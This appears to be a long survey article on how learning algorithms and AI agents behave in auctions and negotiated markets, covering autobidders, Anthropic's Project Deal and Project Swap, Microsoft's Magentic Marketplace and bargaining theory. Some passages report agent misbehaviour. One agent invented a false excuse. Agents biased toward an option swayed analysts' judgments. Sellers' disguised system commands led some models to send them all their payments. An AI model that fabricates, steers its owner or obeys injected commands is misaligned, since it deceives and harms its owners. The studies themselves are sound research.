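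Suppose players 2 and 3 choose left half the time and player 1 does so 52 percent of the time. If a is about 1.08, this is the equilibrium, so player 1 must stay there. If a is 1, player 1 should move to 50 percent, but player 1 has the same information in both cases, so an uncoupled rule leaves player 1 at 52 percent. By symmetry, no player's rule corrects that player's own small departures from equilibrium. The diagonal entries of the matrix that describes small movements around the equilibrium are therefore all zero, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. They cannot all have negative real parts, as stability in Hart and Mas-Colell's sense requires.

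The theorem rules out any smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule that reaches the Nash equilibrium in every game, even if "every game" means only the games close to this one. It leaves several possibilities open:

- Some uncoupled rules reach Nash equilibria in special families of games, such as two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Others reach correlated equilibria in general.
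- Random experimentation helps if agents also have some memory. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that remembering the last two periods is enough to reach an equilibrium without randomisation, where one exists.
- Rules with extra internal state can learn the equilibrium of the three-player example, as *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) recounts.
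- When there are many players relative to the number of actions, a simple rule succeeds in almost all games that have an equilibrium without randomisation, according to *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023).

In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) dropped the restriction on information, allowing a rule to use everyone's payoffs. They studied a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop, and proved that no continuous rule whose next step depends only on the current mixed strategies can make play converge to exactly that set of equilibria from every starting point. For some games close to this one, the same holds even for approximate equilibria, in which agents could still gain a little by switching strategies. The theorem does not cover rules that use randomness or memory.

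Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the proof for exact equilibria requires a coincidence in the payoffs that almost no game has, and a demanding definition of convergence. Without these, a rule can succeed by picking a Nash equilibrium and moving straight towards it, but finding the equilibrium is believed to be intractable in general. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no rule with easily computed steps can guarantee convergence in all games unless equilibria are easy to compute.

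A designer has to study the auction and the learning algorithm together, because they can't safely assume that agents will learn the equilibrium in general. Agents may still learn it in a particular auction.

### Lying to one's own agent

Kolumbus and Nisan studied two owners who each enter a value into a multiplicative-weights agent. The agents play the same auction many times, and each never bids above the value its owner entered.

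In a second-price auction with reported values of 1 and 0.5, the agents start with random bids, and the low-value agent wins a few times. The high-value agent soon learns to bid above 0.5. Any such bid always wins and earns the same amount, because the rival's bid sets the price, so the agent ends up spreading its bids evenly between 0.5 and 1. From then on, every bid the low-value agent could make earns zero, so its weights stop changing while many low bids still have substantial probability. Those low bids set the price. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation, the winner paid an average of about 0.27 instead of 0.5.

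This gives owners a reason to exaggerate. Suppose an owner's true value is 0.4 and the rival owner truthfully reports 0.5.

| Auction | Owner reports 0.4 | Owner reports 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | loses and gains 0 | wins, pays about 0.27 and gains about 0.13 |
| First-price | loses and gains 0 | wins, pays about 0.5 and loses about 0.1 |

In the second-price auction, the lie is profitable, and the item goes to the owner who values it less, which cuts efficiency to 80 percent. The proof that truthful bidding is dominant still holds for a single auction, where rival bids are fixed, but over many auctions one agent's bids affect what the other learns. The lie would lose money if the rival's agent always bid 0.5, but that agent would lose the auction anyway, so it has no regret about bidding less.

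The rival owner may have no good reply. If the first owner reports 2, the rival can win only by reporting more than 2, and would then pay an average of at least about 1 for an item worth 0.5. Kolumbus and Nisan find many equilibria between the owners. In these, one owner exaggerates as much as possible and the other reports any of a wide range of lower values. They see no natural way to predict which equilibrium the owners would reach.

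In a first-price auction, the high-value agent pays its own bid, so it has a reason to lower it. If it bids below 0.5, the other agent starts to win and learns to bid more, so the price settles near 0.5. As with truthful bids in a second-price auction, the owner with the higher report wins and pays about the lower report, so an owner has no reason to lie. Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for "mean-based" algorithms, which rarely choose bids that have done clearly worse in the past, assuming that the long-run distribution of bids converges. Other no-regret agents could end up in the pattern of equal bids described above, for example by following a fixed schedule for as long as the other agent does.

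Truthful reporting is also not the best strategy for owners when a first-price auction sells two ad slots, one with half as many clicks as the other. If two owners both value a click at 1, the predicted equilibrium has one report an enormous value and the other about 0.54. The auctioneer then gets 11 percent of the total value, compared with 31 percent when both report truthfully, and the owners keep the rest. This prediction relies on a formula that closely fits the simulations, but Kolumbus and Nisan could not derive it.

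The results for second-price auctions also depend on the setup. Earlier research found that agents end up bidding truthfully if they all bid at random for a long period before they start learning. Kolumbus and Nisan expect smaller revenue losses when there are many advertisers. But *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) finds that collusion could reduce the seller's revenue to zero if agents can pay one another outside the auction.

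Owners can also gain by lying to their agents outside auctions. In Kolumbus and Nisan's companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), two firms tell their agents what a unit costs to make, and the agents learn how much to produce. The price is 1 minus total output, and the true unit cost is 1/2. With honest reports, each firm produces 1/6 and earns 1/36. If one firm claims a cost of 3/8, its agent produces more, the other agent learns to produce less, and the lying firm's profit rises to 1/32. If both firms lie optimally, each claims a cost of 2/5, overproduces, and earns only 1/50. The false report works as a commitment because the owner can anticipate how the rival's agent will adapt, while a no-regret agent only responds to what has happened.

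### Agents with a return target

The agents discussed so far maximise profit, meaning value minus payment. Many autobidders instead maximise the total value they win while keeping it at least τ times what they spend. Economists call these autobidders *value maximisers*. With τ = 1, the agent may spend up to the full value of what it buys.

If two ad spaces are each worth $10 to an advertiser and cost $4 and $14, a profit maximiser buys only the first. A value maximiser with τ = 1 buys both, because it gets $20 of value for $18. To win the second space in a second-price auction, it has to bid over $14 for something worth $10. If the first space cost $8, the total would be $22, and it would have to give up the second. The best bid for one space therefore depends on the price of the other, so bidding one's value is no longer a dominant strategy.

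The instruction also sets a target only for the average return, so the agent cannot tell whether its owner would have objected to the second purchase, which loses $4.

The second-price rule still makes the agent's task easier. The agent's bids don't affect the prices it pays, so it only needs to buy the spaces with the most value per dollar. It can do this by bidding each space's value multiplied by a single number, m. It then wins every space whose price is below that bid. *Autobidding with Constraints* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta, 2019) derives a general formula of this kind for agents with several constraints and shows that it is near-optimal if and only if the underlying auction is truthful for profit maximisers.

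They also show how much value such agents can waste. Here is their worst-case example with specific numbers, where both advertisers have τ = 1:

| | Ad space 1 | Ad space 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser A's value | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| Advertiser B's value | 1.00 | 0 |
| A's bid (11 times its value) | 1.21 | 9.90 |
| B's bid (1.005 times its value) | 1.005 | 0 |

A wins both spaces, paying 1.005 for the first and nothing for the second. Together they are worth 1.01 to A, so it meets its target. B could win the first space only by paying 1.21 for something worth 1, which would break its target. Neither agent can improve its result, but the total value is 1.01 out of a possible 1.90, an efficiency of 53 percent. Two profit maximisers would have bid their values in the same auction and reached 100 percent.

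More extreme numbers bring efficiency close to 50 percent, but never below it. The proof for τ = 1 compares the equilibrium with the best allocation. No value is lost on spaces that both give to the same advertiser. For any other space, the equilibrium winner paid at least the bid of the advertiser who should have won. That advertiser bid at least its value for the space, since an agent with this target has no reason to bid lower. The value lost is therefore no more than total spending, which the targets limit to the total value won. The best possible total value is then at most twice the equilibrium total.

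With budgets and other targets, the same bound applies to *liquid welfare*, the most that advertisers could pay for what they win within their constraints. Aggarwal and colleagues' 2024 survey covers later work on other auctions. These are the guarantees for agents with return targets and no budgets:

| Auction | Guaranteed share of the best liquid welfare |
|---|---|
| Second-price or VCG, one multiplier per agent | 50% |
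| First-price, one multiplier per agent | 100% |
| First-price, any bids | 50% |
| First-price, some agents maximise profit | about 46% |
| Truthful auction with a partly random winner, two bidders | about 53% |
| First-price auction with a partly random winner, two bidders | about 56% |
| Generalised second-price, several slots | none |

The figure is 100 percent because an agent that pays its own bids and uses one multiplier meets a target of 1 only if the multiplier is at most 1. It has no reason to choose a multiplier below 1, so it bids its true values. When agents can choose a separate bid for each space, each can do better individually, and the guarantee drops to 50 percent.

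A platform that can estimate the advertisers' values can improve on these figures by setting a minimum price for each advertiser. If every estimate is between half the true value and the full value, these prices raise the guarantee in VCG from 50 percent to 67 percent.

These guarantees describe equilibria, which autobidders may not reach. The survey reports that two autobidders can have two stable equilibria, where the starting bids determine which one they reach, and that three can cycle forever. But the designer may not need convergence, because agents that all maximise profit within a budget and use a particular gradient-based algorithm achieve at least half the best possible liquid welfare even if their bids never settle. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) gives a learning algorithm for value maximisers, with a similar guarantee when they all use it.

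The bounds also assume that owners give honest instructions. It can be hard to tell whether honesty is in an owner's interest when the same instructions may lead to several outcomes. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) discusses a strict test that compares the worst outcome of an honest report with the best outcome of a lie. An auction can fail this test even if a cautious owner would choose to be honest.

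*Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) analyses what happens when owners choose their instructions strategically. If owners can set budgets, any equilibrium in which they do not randomise achieves at least half the best possible liquid welfare. If they can state only a value per click or a return target, the best possible liquid welfare can exceed the equilibrium's by a factor proportional to the number of advertisers. A designer can therefore protect efficiency by choosing which instructions the interface accepts, without changing the auction.

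### Choosing which agent to deploy

Owners also choose the model, the prompt and the tools their agents use. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat this choice as a game played before the agents meet. In their example, two owners deploy agents to bargain over a contract. Each owner picks an expensive or a cheap model, and the second owner can add a market-price tool that improves its agent's bargaining position. The table gives the first owner's payoff and then the second's.

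| Second owner's choice | First owner: expensive | First owner: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Expensive with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Cheap with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The first owner does best with the cheap model whatever the second does, and the second always does best with the cheap model and the tool. They each earn 3.90, although both would earn more with expensive models and no tool. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models and their combined earnings rise from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second owner earns slightly less.

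Madmon and Tennenholtz made up these payoffs, but they also built a version from data on bargaining between 13 language models. In its only equilibrium, one owner chooses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Restricting both owners to Gemini models raises the total payoff by 11 percent, provided the platform also excludes Gemini 1.5 Flash. If that model remains available, both owners choosing it is a second equilibrium, and its total is lower than with no restriction. Vouchers that owners receive only if both follow the platform's recommendation raise the total by about 30 percent, at an expected cost of about 10 percent of the original total. The platform needs the payoffs for every pair of models to calculate any of these measures, and each new model adds a row and column to the table.

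## Agents that trade goods for people: Project Deal and Project Swap

Unlike the bidders in the last two sections, an agent that shops for its owner rarely gets exact numbers from them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run two markets among its employees in which agents had to work out from a short conversation what their owners wanted.

In both markets, the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals as they went, without an auction or a matching procedure. If a deal needs both agents' consent, and each agent accepts only what it prefers to its current position, every deal makes both sides better off according to the preferences the agents act on. The agents may still miss worthwhile deals, and no bargaining rule can always prevent this when values are private, as the next section explains. The owners gain only if their agents' preferences resemble their own.

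### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long classified-ads market in the company's San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. The interviews took less than ten minutes each, and the answers became the agents' prompts. Each employee had a budget of $100 and afterwards received that amount plus their sales minus their purchases. The agents took turns in an office chat channel, where they could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. The employees could not intervene or approve anything.

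Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant's agent had a 50% chance of running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The real market was one of the all-Opus ones, and participants did not learn which one until they had filled in a survey.

In the real market, the agents found partners and agreed on prices without a set protocol. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange the goods. When asked, 46 percent said they would pay for a service like this. But the number of deals doesn't measure efficiency. The agents listed more than 500 items and most did not sell, which could mean that the agents missed good trades or that nobody wanted the items.

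The two mixed markets showed how much owners lose by having a weaker agent. In this table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
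| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so the better model was worth 12 or 13 percent of the average price to a buyer or a seller. Some gaps were much larger. A Haiku agent asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $35, while an Opus agent asked $60 for the same ruby and several interested buyers pushed the price up to $65. Anthropic warns that the price estimates may overstate the advantage if Opus agents also picked better opportunities.

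A higher price moves more money from the buyer to the seller without changing the deal's total value. The price gaps therefore matter to owners but not to a designer who cares only about efficiency, while the two extra deals could matter to both.

Owners with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, the average rating was 4.06 for Haiku's deals and 4.05 for Opus's. The survey also asked people to rank their results from all four markets. Among the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Chance could easily produce that split, but with 28 people only a split of 20 to 8 or wider would have been statistically significant, so the survey may have been too small to detect a mild preference for Opus. Owners may also have cared more about which items they ended up with than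 about a few dollars. In any case, owners who can't tell that their agent got a poor price have no reason to switch to a better agent.

Telling an agent to bargain hard had no measurable effect. Sellers whose agents were told to do so were not significantly more likely to sell. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the gap shrank to about $1. Buyers whose agents were told to bargain hard paid 56 cents more on average, which was not a statistically significant difference. The agents did follow instructions about style. One employee asked for "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and his agent stayed in character while buying a broken bicycle.

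This evidence is weaker than the evidence about models, because Anthropic assigned the models at random but let people choose their own instructions. People who ask for hard bargaining may differ from others in ways that hide an effect of the instructions. Anthropic also notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies do affect how well their agents perform.

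### Project Swap

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) is a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy.

Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This time Anthropic chose the instructions, so the result can't be due to differences between people who choose aggressive instructions and people who don't. The result still depends on which models and instructions Anthropic compared. Two similar models might get nearly the same outcomes, and an instruction to accept any offer would presumably change outcomes a great deal.

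The participants also ranked ten books themselves so that Anthropic could check the agents' guesses. The agents put 61 percent of the possible pairs of books in the same order as their owners did, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. It concludes that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents didn't know enough about their owners.

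A rough calculation shows how much an owner could lose from that ignorance. Suppose that the owner's values for the books and the agent's estimates of them follow a joint normal distribution. Agreement on 61 percent of pairs then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. If the agent could take whichever of the ten books it rated highest, with no rivals and no haggling, the owner's average gain over a random book would be 34 percent of what they would gain by choosing for themselves. Agreement on two thirds of pairs would raise this to 50 percent. The true figure depends on which books the agent confuses, since mixing up two that the owner dislikes does no harm.

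### Efficient trades that leave the owners worse off

Suppose Ana brings a cookbook, Ben a thriller and Cy an atlas. In the interview, Ana names thrillers as a favourite subject, Ben names maps and Cy names cooking. Ana already has a copy of Ben's thriller, Ben has a copy of Cy's atlas and Cy has a copy of Ana's cookbook, but none of them mentions this.

| | Cookbook | Thriller | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
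| Ana's agent thinks | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Ana's true values | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Ben's agent thinks | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Ben's true values | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Cy's agent thinks | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Cy's true values | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The agents arrange a three-way exchange that gives Ana the thriller, Ben the atlas and Cy the cookbook. By the agents' figures, everyone gains and the total value rises from 3 to 30, the highest possible. In fact, each owner ends up with a duplicate worth 0 to them, so the total falls from 3 to 0. The opposite exchange, with the atlas going to Ana, the cookbook to Ben and the thriller to Cy, would have raised the actual total to 30.

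A better mechanism would not have helped. Under top trading cycles, each agent points to whoever has the book it wants most, and agents that form a closed loop trade. These three agents would form a loop immediately and receive the same duplicates. The method is strategy-proof, meaning that agents can't gain by lying about their preferences, but this would not have changed the result because none of the agents lied.

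In *Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler*, Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura (2026) had people reallocate objects under four procedures that all give the same outcome when everyone reports their preferences honestly. The procedure built on stop-or-continue questions achieved significantly higher efficiency than the other three. A better procedure can reduce reporting mistakes, but an agent still can't report a preference it never learned.

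### Separating missing information from poor trading

An observer who has both the owners' rankings and the agents' estimates can divide a market's shortfall into two parts. Write V(x) for the total value of an allocation x to the owners. Let x be the allocation the agents reached, xᴬ the best one according to their estimates, and x* the best one for the owners. Then

V(x*) − V(x) = [V(x*) − V(xᴬ)] + [V(xᴬ) − V(x)].

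The difference between V(x*) and V(xᴬ) is the loss from missing information, because it would remain even if the agents traded perfectly. The difference between V(xᴬ) and V(x) is the loss from imperfect trading. If only rankings are available, the observer can replace values with the position of each person's book in that person's ranking.

This division can mislead, because the two problems interact. Suppose that the trading floor in the example allows only two-way swaps. No two agents would both agree to one, whether they use their mistaken estimates or the true values. The total value to the owners in each case is:

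| | Two-way swaps only | Any exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Agents use their estimates | 3 | 0 |
| Agents know the true values | 3 | 30 |

With two-way swaps and mistaken estimates, the owners end up with 3 out of a possible 30, a shortfall of 27. By the formula, the information loss is 30 and the trading loss is −3, because failing to trade kept the owners from a bad exchange. But telling the agents the true values and changing nothing else would leave the total at 3. By that test, the trading floor accounts for the whole shortfall.

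Anthropic's diagnosis would therefore be most secure if it also held in the other order. A designer could check this by giving the agents their owners' full rankings and letting them haggle on the same floor as before. If the owners then got close to the best allocation, missing information would be the main problem on either calculation. If they did not, longer interviews alone would achieve little.

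"Missing information" also covers failures with different remedies. An owner may never have mentioned something relevant, which a longer interview helps with, or the agent may have drawn the wrong conclusion from what the owner said, which a more capable model might avoid. The owner may also have no stable ranking to discover. If people ranked the ten books again a week later and matched their first ranking on only 80 percent of pairs, we could hardly expect an agent to do better.

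### Why objectives have gaps, and what fills them

An agent in Project Deal bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. It had judged his taste correctly, but nothing in its instructions ruled out a duplicate.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this kind of gap to one in a contract. A contract is incomplete if it doesn't specify the intended behaviour in every situation that might arise. They argue that human contracts are usually, and perhaps unavoidably, incomplete, and that the reward or objective people give an AI system has the same defect. Ideally, a contract would cover every situation, which economists call a *complete contingent contract*, but *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) notes that attempts to write one end up complex and strange. People can't foresee everything, and spelling out even the cases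 they can foresee takes time, so a buyer who had to list every unwanted purchase in advance might save no effort by delegating the shopping.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because laws and social norms outside the contract fill them. Courts supply reasonable terms, trades have customs, and an employee sent to buy office chairs knows not to buy stolen ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that could use these laws and norms to interpret incomplete instructions, as people do.

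In Project Deal, the agents filled gaps in their instructions with guesses from the interview and habits from training. One employee, Mikaela, told her agent that it could buy itself any gift under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. Another agent, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, apologised for its slow reply and, unprompted, made up the excuse that it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that it was playing the part of a person online.

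An agent could also ask its owner whenever the instructions run out, which Project Deal did not allow, but the agent may influence the answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with AI agents that had been randomly set to favour a particular option. The analysts chose that option 86 percent of the time. The effect may be weaker in shopping, since owners may know their taste in books better than analysts know the right statistical method. Still, an agent that asks "Shall I buy this one?" may learn less about its owner than one that asks what the owner already has.

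Aldridge (2026) argues in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that the binding constraint on market design is now how much participants can report, whereas in earlier periods it was trader rationality and speed. A market's designer can loosen this constraint without changing the trading rules, for instance by requiring every interview to cover what the owner already has.

### Magentic Marketplace and the choice among offers

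In both Anthropic markets, colleagues traded small items through one developer's models. Project Deal's participants were volunteers, and one told the interviewer that it was important to seem nice and "not a haggler". Strangers with more money at stake might instruct their agents very differently, and businesses might try to exploit them.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested some of these conditions in a simulation built mainly at Microsoft. Agents for up to 100 invented customers dealt with agents for up to 300 invented businesses, either restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features such as outdoor seating. A customer's payoff was

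U = V × F − P,

where P is the price paid, V is twice the average price of the items, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If a dish costs $11 on average, a restaurant that has it for $10 along with live music and outdoor seating gives the customer 22 − 10 = $12. One that charges $8 but has no live music gives them −$8.

The agents were told everything the customer needed and instructed to meet that need at the lowest price. The customers had no other preferences, so the agents' objectives had none of the gaps found in the Anthropic markets. Bansal and colleagues attribute the remaining losses to the agents' mistakes, not to misaligned incentives.

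When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total payoff for customers. With an ordinary text search, the leading models did worse, though they still beat a rule that picks the cheapest business with the right menu and ignores other features. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut customers' total payoff by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini contacted all of them but did no better.

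One likely cause is that every model favoured the first proposal it received. The models accepted the first proposal between 60 and 100 percent of the time and almost never accepted the third. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time. This doesn't harm the customer if the offers are equally good. But an agent that contacts many unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor offer first, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that this is why longer lists led to worse purchases.

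Sellers could also override some agents' instructions. The researchers had businesses add fake awards, invented reviews or text disguised as system commands to their descriptions. When a business used disguised commands, GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models often sent it all their payments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully, much as newer models bid more truthfully in the auction experiments.

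A preference for early offers also pushes businesses to compete on speed. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this preference makes responding first 10 to 30 times as valuable as responding later, so a restaurant would gain more from a faster agent than from better food or lower prices. Financial exchanges have faced a similar race among high-frequency traders. One remedy Aldridge covers is the batch auction, which collects orders over a short interval and processes them together. A marketplace could likewise hold all the proposals for a request and deliver them together, although an agent might then favour whichever it reads first.

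## Bargaining and double auctions between agents with private values

Two agents that are each free to refuse a deal may miss one that would benefit both, because neither knows what the other would accept. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rules can fully prevent this when both sides' values are private. The one-sided auctions described earlier avoid the problem because only the bidders have private values.

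### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider a seller who owns an item worth c to them and a buyer who values it at v. Each knows their own value and treats the other's as a random draw. The draws are independent, each trader's value could fall anywhere in some range, and the two ranges overlap. Both traders are neutral towards risk. Under these conditions, no mechanism has all four of these properties:

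- It is efficient: the item changes hands whenever v is greater than c, and never when v is less than c.
- It is incentive compatible: honest reporting is a Bayesian equilibrium.
- It is voluntary: no trader who knows their own value expects to lose by taking part.
- It needs no outside subsidy: the seller receives what the buyer pays.

The revelation principle extends the result to every kind of haggling, however many rounds it has, provided that the traders play an equilibrium.

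To see why, suppose that each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that a mechanism has the first three properties. A buyer with value v gets the item whenever the seller's value is lower, which happens with probability v. If this buyer pretended to have a slightly lower value, v − ε, they would get the item with probability v − ε, on the terms meant for the lower-value buyer, and it would be worth ε more to them than to that buyer. For honesty to be the buyer's best choice, their expected gain must therefore rise with v at a rate of at least v. The gain is at least 0 when v = 0, so it is at least v²/2 for any v, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same argument, the seller must also gain at least 1/6 on average.

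The two traders therefore need an average gain of 1/3 between them, but trade doesn't create that much. Write g for the gap v − c. Positive gaps have density 1 − g, so the average gain from making every worthwhile trade is

∫₀¹ g(1 − g) dg = 1/6.

An outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

Efficient trade can be possible when the theorem's conditions do not hold. For example, if the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade is also possible if the traders are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they would pay.

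### How much the best rules lose

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a rule in which a buyer and a seller each name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two. This is the smallest *double auction*, an auction in which both buyers and sellers submit prices.

If both traders named their true values, they would make every worthwhile trade. But a buyer can get a better price by bidding less, and a seller by asking for more. In the uniform case, the rule has an equilibrium in which a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and a seller with value c asks 2c/3 + 1/4. They trade only if v − c is at least 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.6 bids about 0.48 and a seller with a value of 0.4 asks about 0.52, so they miss a trade worth 0.2.

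The average gain in this equilibrium is the same integral as before, but starting from a gap of 1/4, which gives 9/64, or 84 percent of the possible 1/6. The loss is this small, even though only 56 percent of worthwhile trades take place, because the missing trades are the least valuable. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that in the uniform case no equilibrium of any voluntary, unsubsidised rule has a higher average gain.

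| Rule | When the traders trade | Average total gain | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient rule with an outside subsidy of 1/6 | v > c | 1/6 | 100% |
| Split the difference, equilibrium above | v − c ≥ 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | c ≤ 1/2 ≤ v | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker who maximises profit | v − c ≥ 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

The fixed price is strategy-proof, since each trader only says yes or no to it. The last row matters for agent marketplaces because a private company may run them. The company's most profitable rule offers the buyer a price of c + 1/2 and the seller a price of v − 1/2, and the company keeps the difference. It earns 1/24 on average, but half of the possible gains from trade are lost.

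The 84 percent also depends on which equilibrium the traders reach. If every seller asks 1 and every buyer bids 0, they never trade, and no trader can gain by changing only their own price.

### Why larger markets lose less

Gresik and Satterthwaite show in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* that the inefficiency of the best mechanisms shrinks as the number of traders grows. In a large market, a single bid rarely affects the price, so a buyer who bids below their value gains little and still risks missing a trade. Traders whose values are close to the market price are the most likely to miss a trade, and their trades are worth the least.

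A simplified version of a rule that Preston McAfee published in 1992 makes the loss easy to calculate. Suppose three buyers value an item at 9, 7 and 5, and three sellers value theirs at 1, 3 and 4. The efficient trades are worth 8, 4 and 1. The rule cancels the least valuable trade and uses its two values as prices, so the other two buyers pay 5 each and the other two sellers receive 4 each. No trader can affect their own price while still trading, so reporting values honestly is a dominant strategy. The two remaining trades are worth 12 out of a possible 13, and the operator keeps 2 of the 12. With a hundred trades, cancelling the smallest would hardly reduce the total.

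### Language models bargaining over one item

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes 15,000 negotiations in which five leading models haggled over single items. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model. Each agent had a private limit, the most it could pay as buyer or the least it could accept as seller, and did not know whether any price would suit both sides. The agents could send messages, but they made binding offers through a separate command, so the researchers could score each deal automatically. This appears to be the research that Yale University publicised in December, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026).

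The model that opened with ambitious offers and conceded gradually got the largest share of the gains and the most deals. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to price discrimination. A seller that starts high and comes down slowly can sell to an eager buyer at a high price and still sell to a reluctant one later at a lower price. A cautious model that conceded quickly got the smallest share of the gains as a buyer, and the fewest deals. With only five models, though, other differences between them could explain part of the pattern.

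MIT Sloan reports that in an MIT competition with more than 180,000 negotiations, warm agents generally did better and aggressive agents reached deadlock more often. This may be compatible with a benefit from ambitious offers, since an agent can make such offers in friendly messages.

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small Qwen3 models to bargain. Training the models to imitate example negotiations roughly doubled their share of the gains but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for their results, then restored the number of deals, but the models lost some of the extra share. The reward did not distinguish sensible refusals from bad acceptances.

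*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compared nine models with an equilibrium benchmark. A buyer who privately knew the demand for a product negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply here because the seller has no private information. If the rules let the buyer make one final offer, they could choose the best quantity and offer a payment that only covers the seller's costs.

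The agents reached agreement in 98.9 percent of 9,840 negotiations and achieved 95.4 percent of the possible gains, before losses from delay. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark, and lost 21 to 34 percent of the possible gains to the delay. The agreement rate also includes deals that an owner would have refused. The weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, while the strongest group never did.

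In Project Deal, owners with a better model got better prices. Liang and Xu found the same pattern among models from one company, but not always across companies. Alibaba's leading Qwen model kept only 27 percent of the gains when selling to other companies' leading models. The prompt mattered more than the model. The patience levels given in the prompt for the two sides accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the division of gains that the experiment's settings explained. An owner can misstate its patience to its own agent, much as advertisers can gain by misstating their values to their own bidding agents.

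### Telling the agents each other's values

Suppose an agent's owner hopes to pay $500 for something but would go up to $1,000. The agent needs to know the higher figure, but a seller's agent that learned it could hold out for almost $1,000. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of disclosing such information to ten models. They kept the rules the same and changed only what the agents knew. Most of the tests used copies of one model on both sides.

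In the double auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices, and the auction stopped at the first pair whose bid was below the ask. Agents with coarse information knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, while agents with full information knew every exact value and cost.

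| Model | Efficiency, coarse information | Efficiency, full information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
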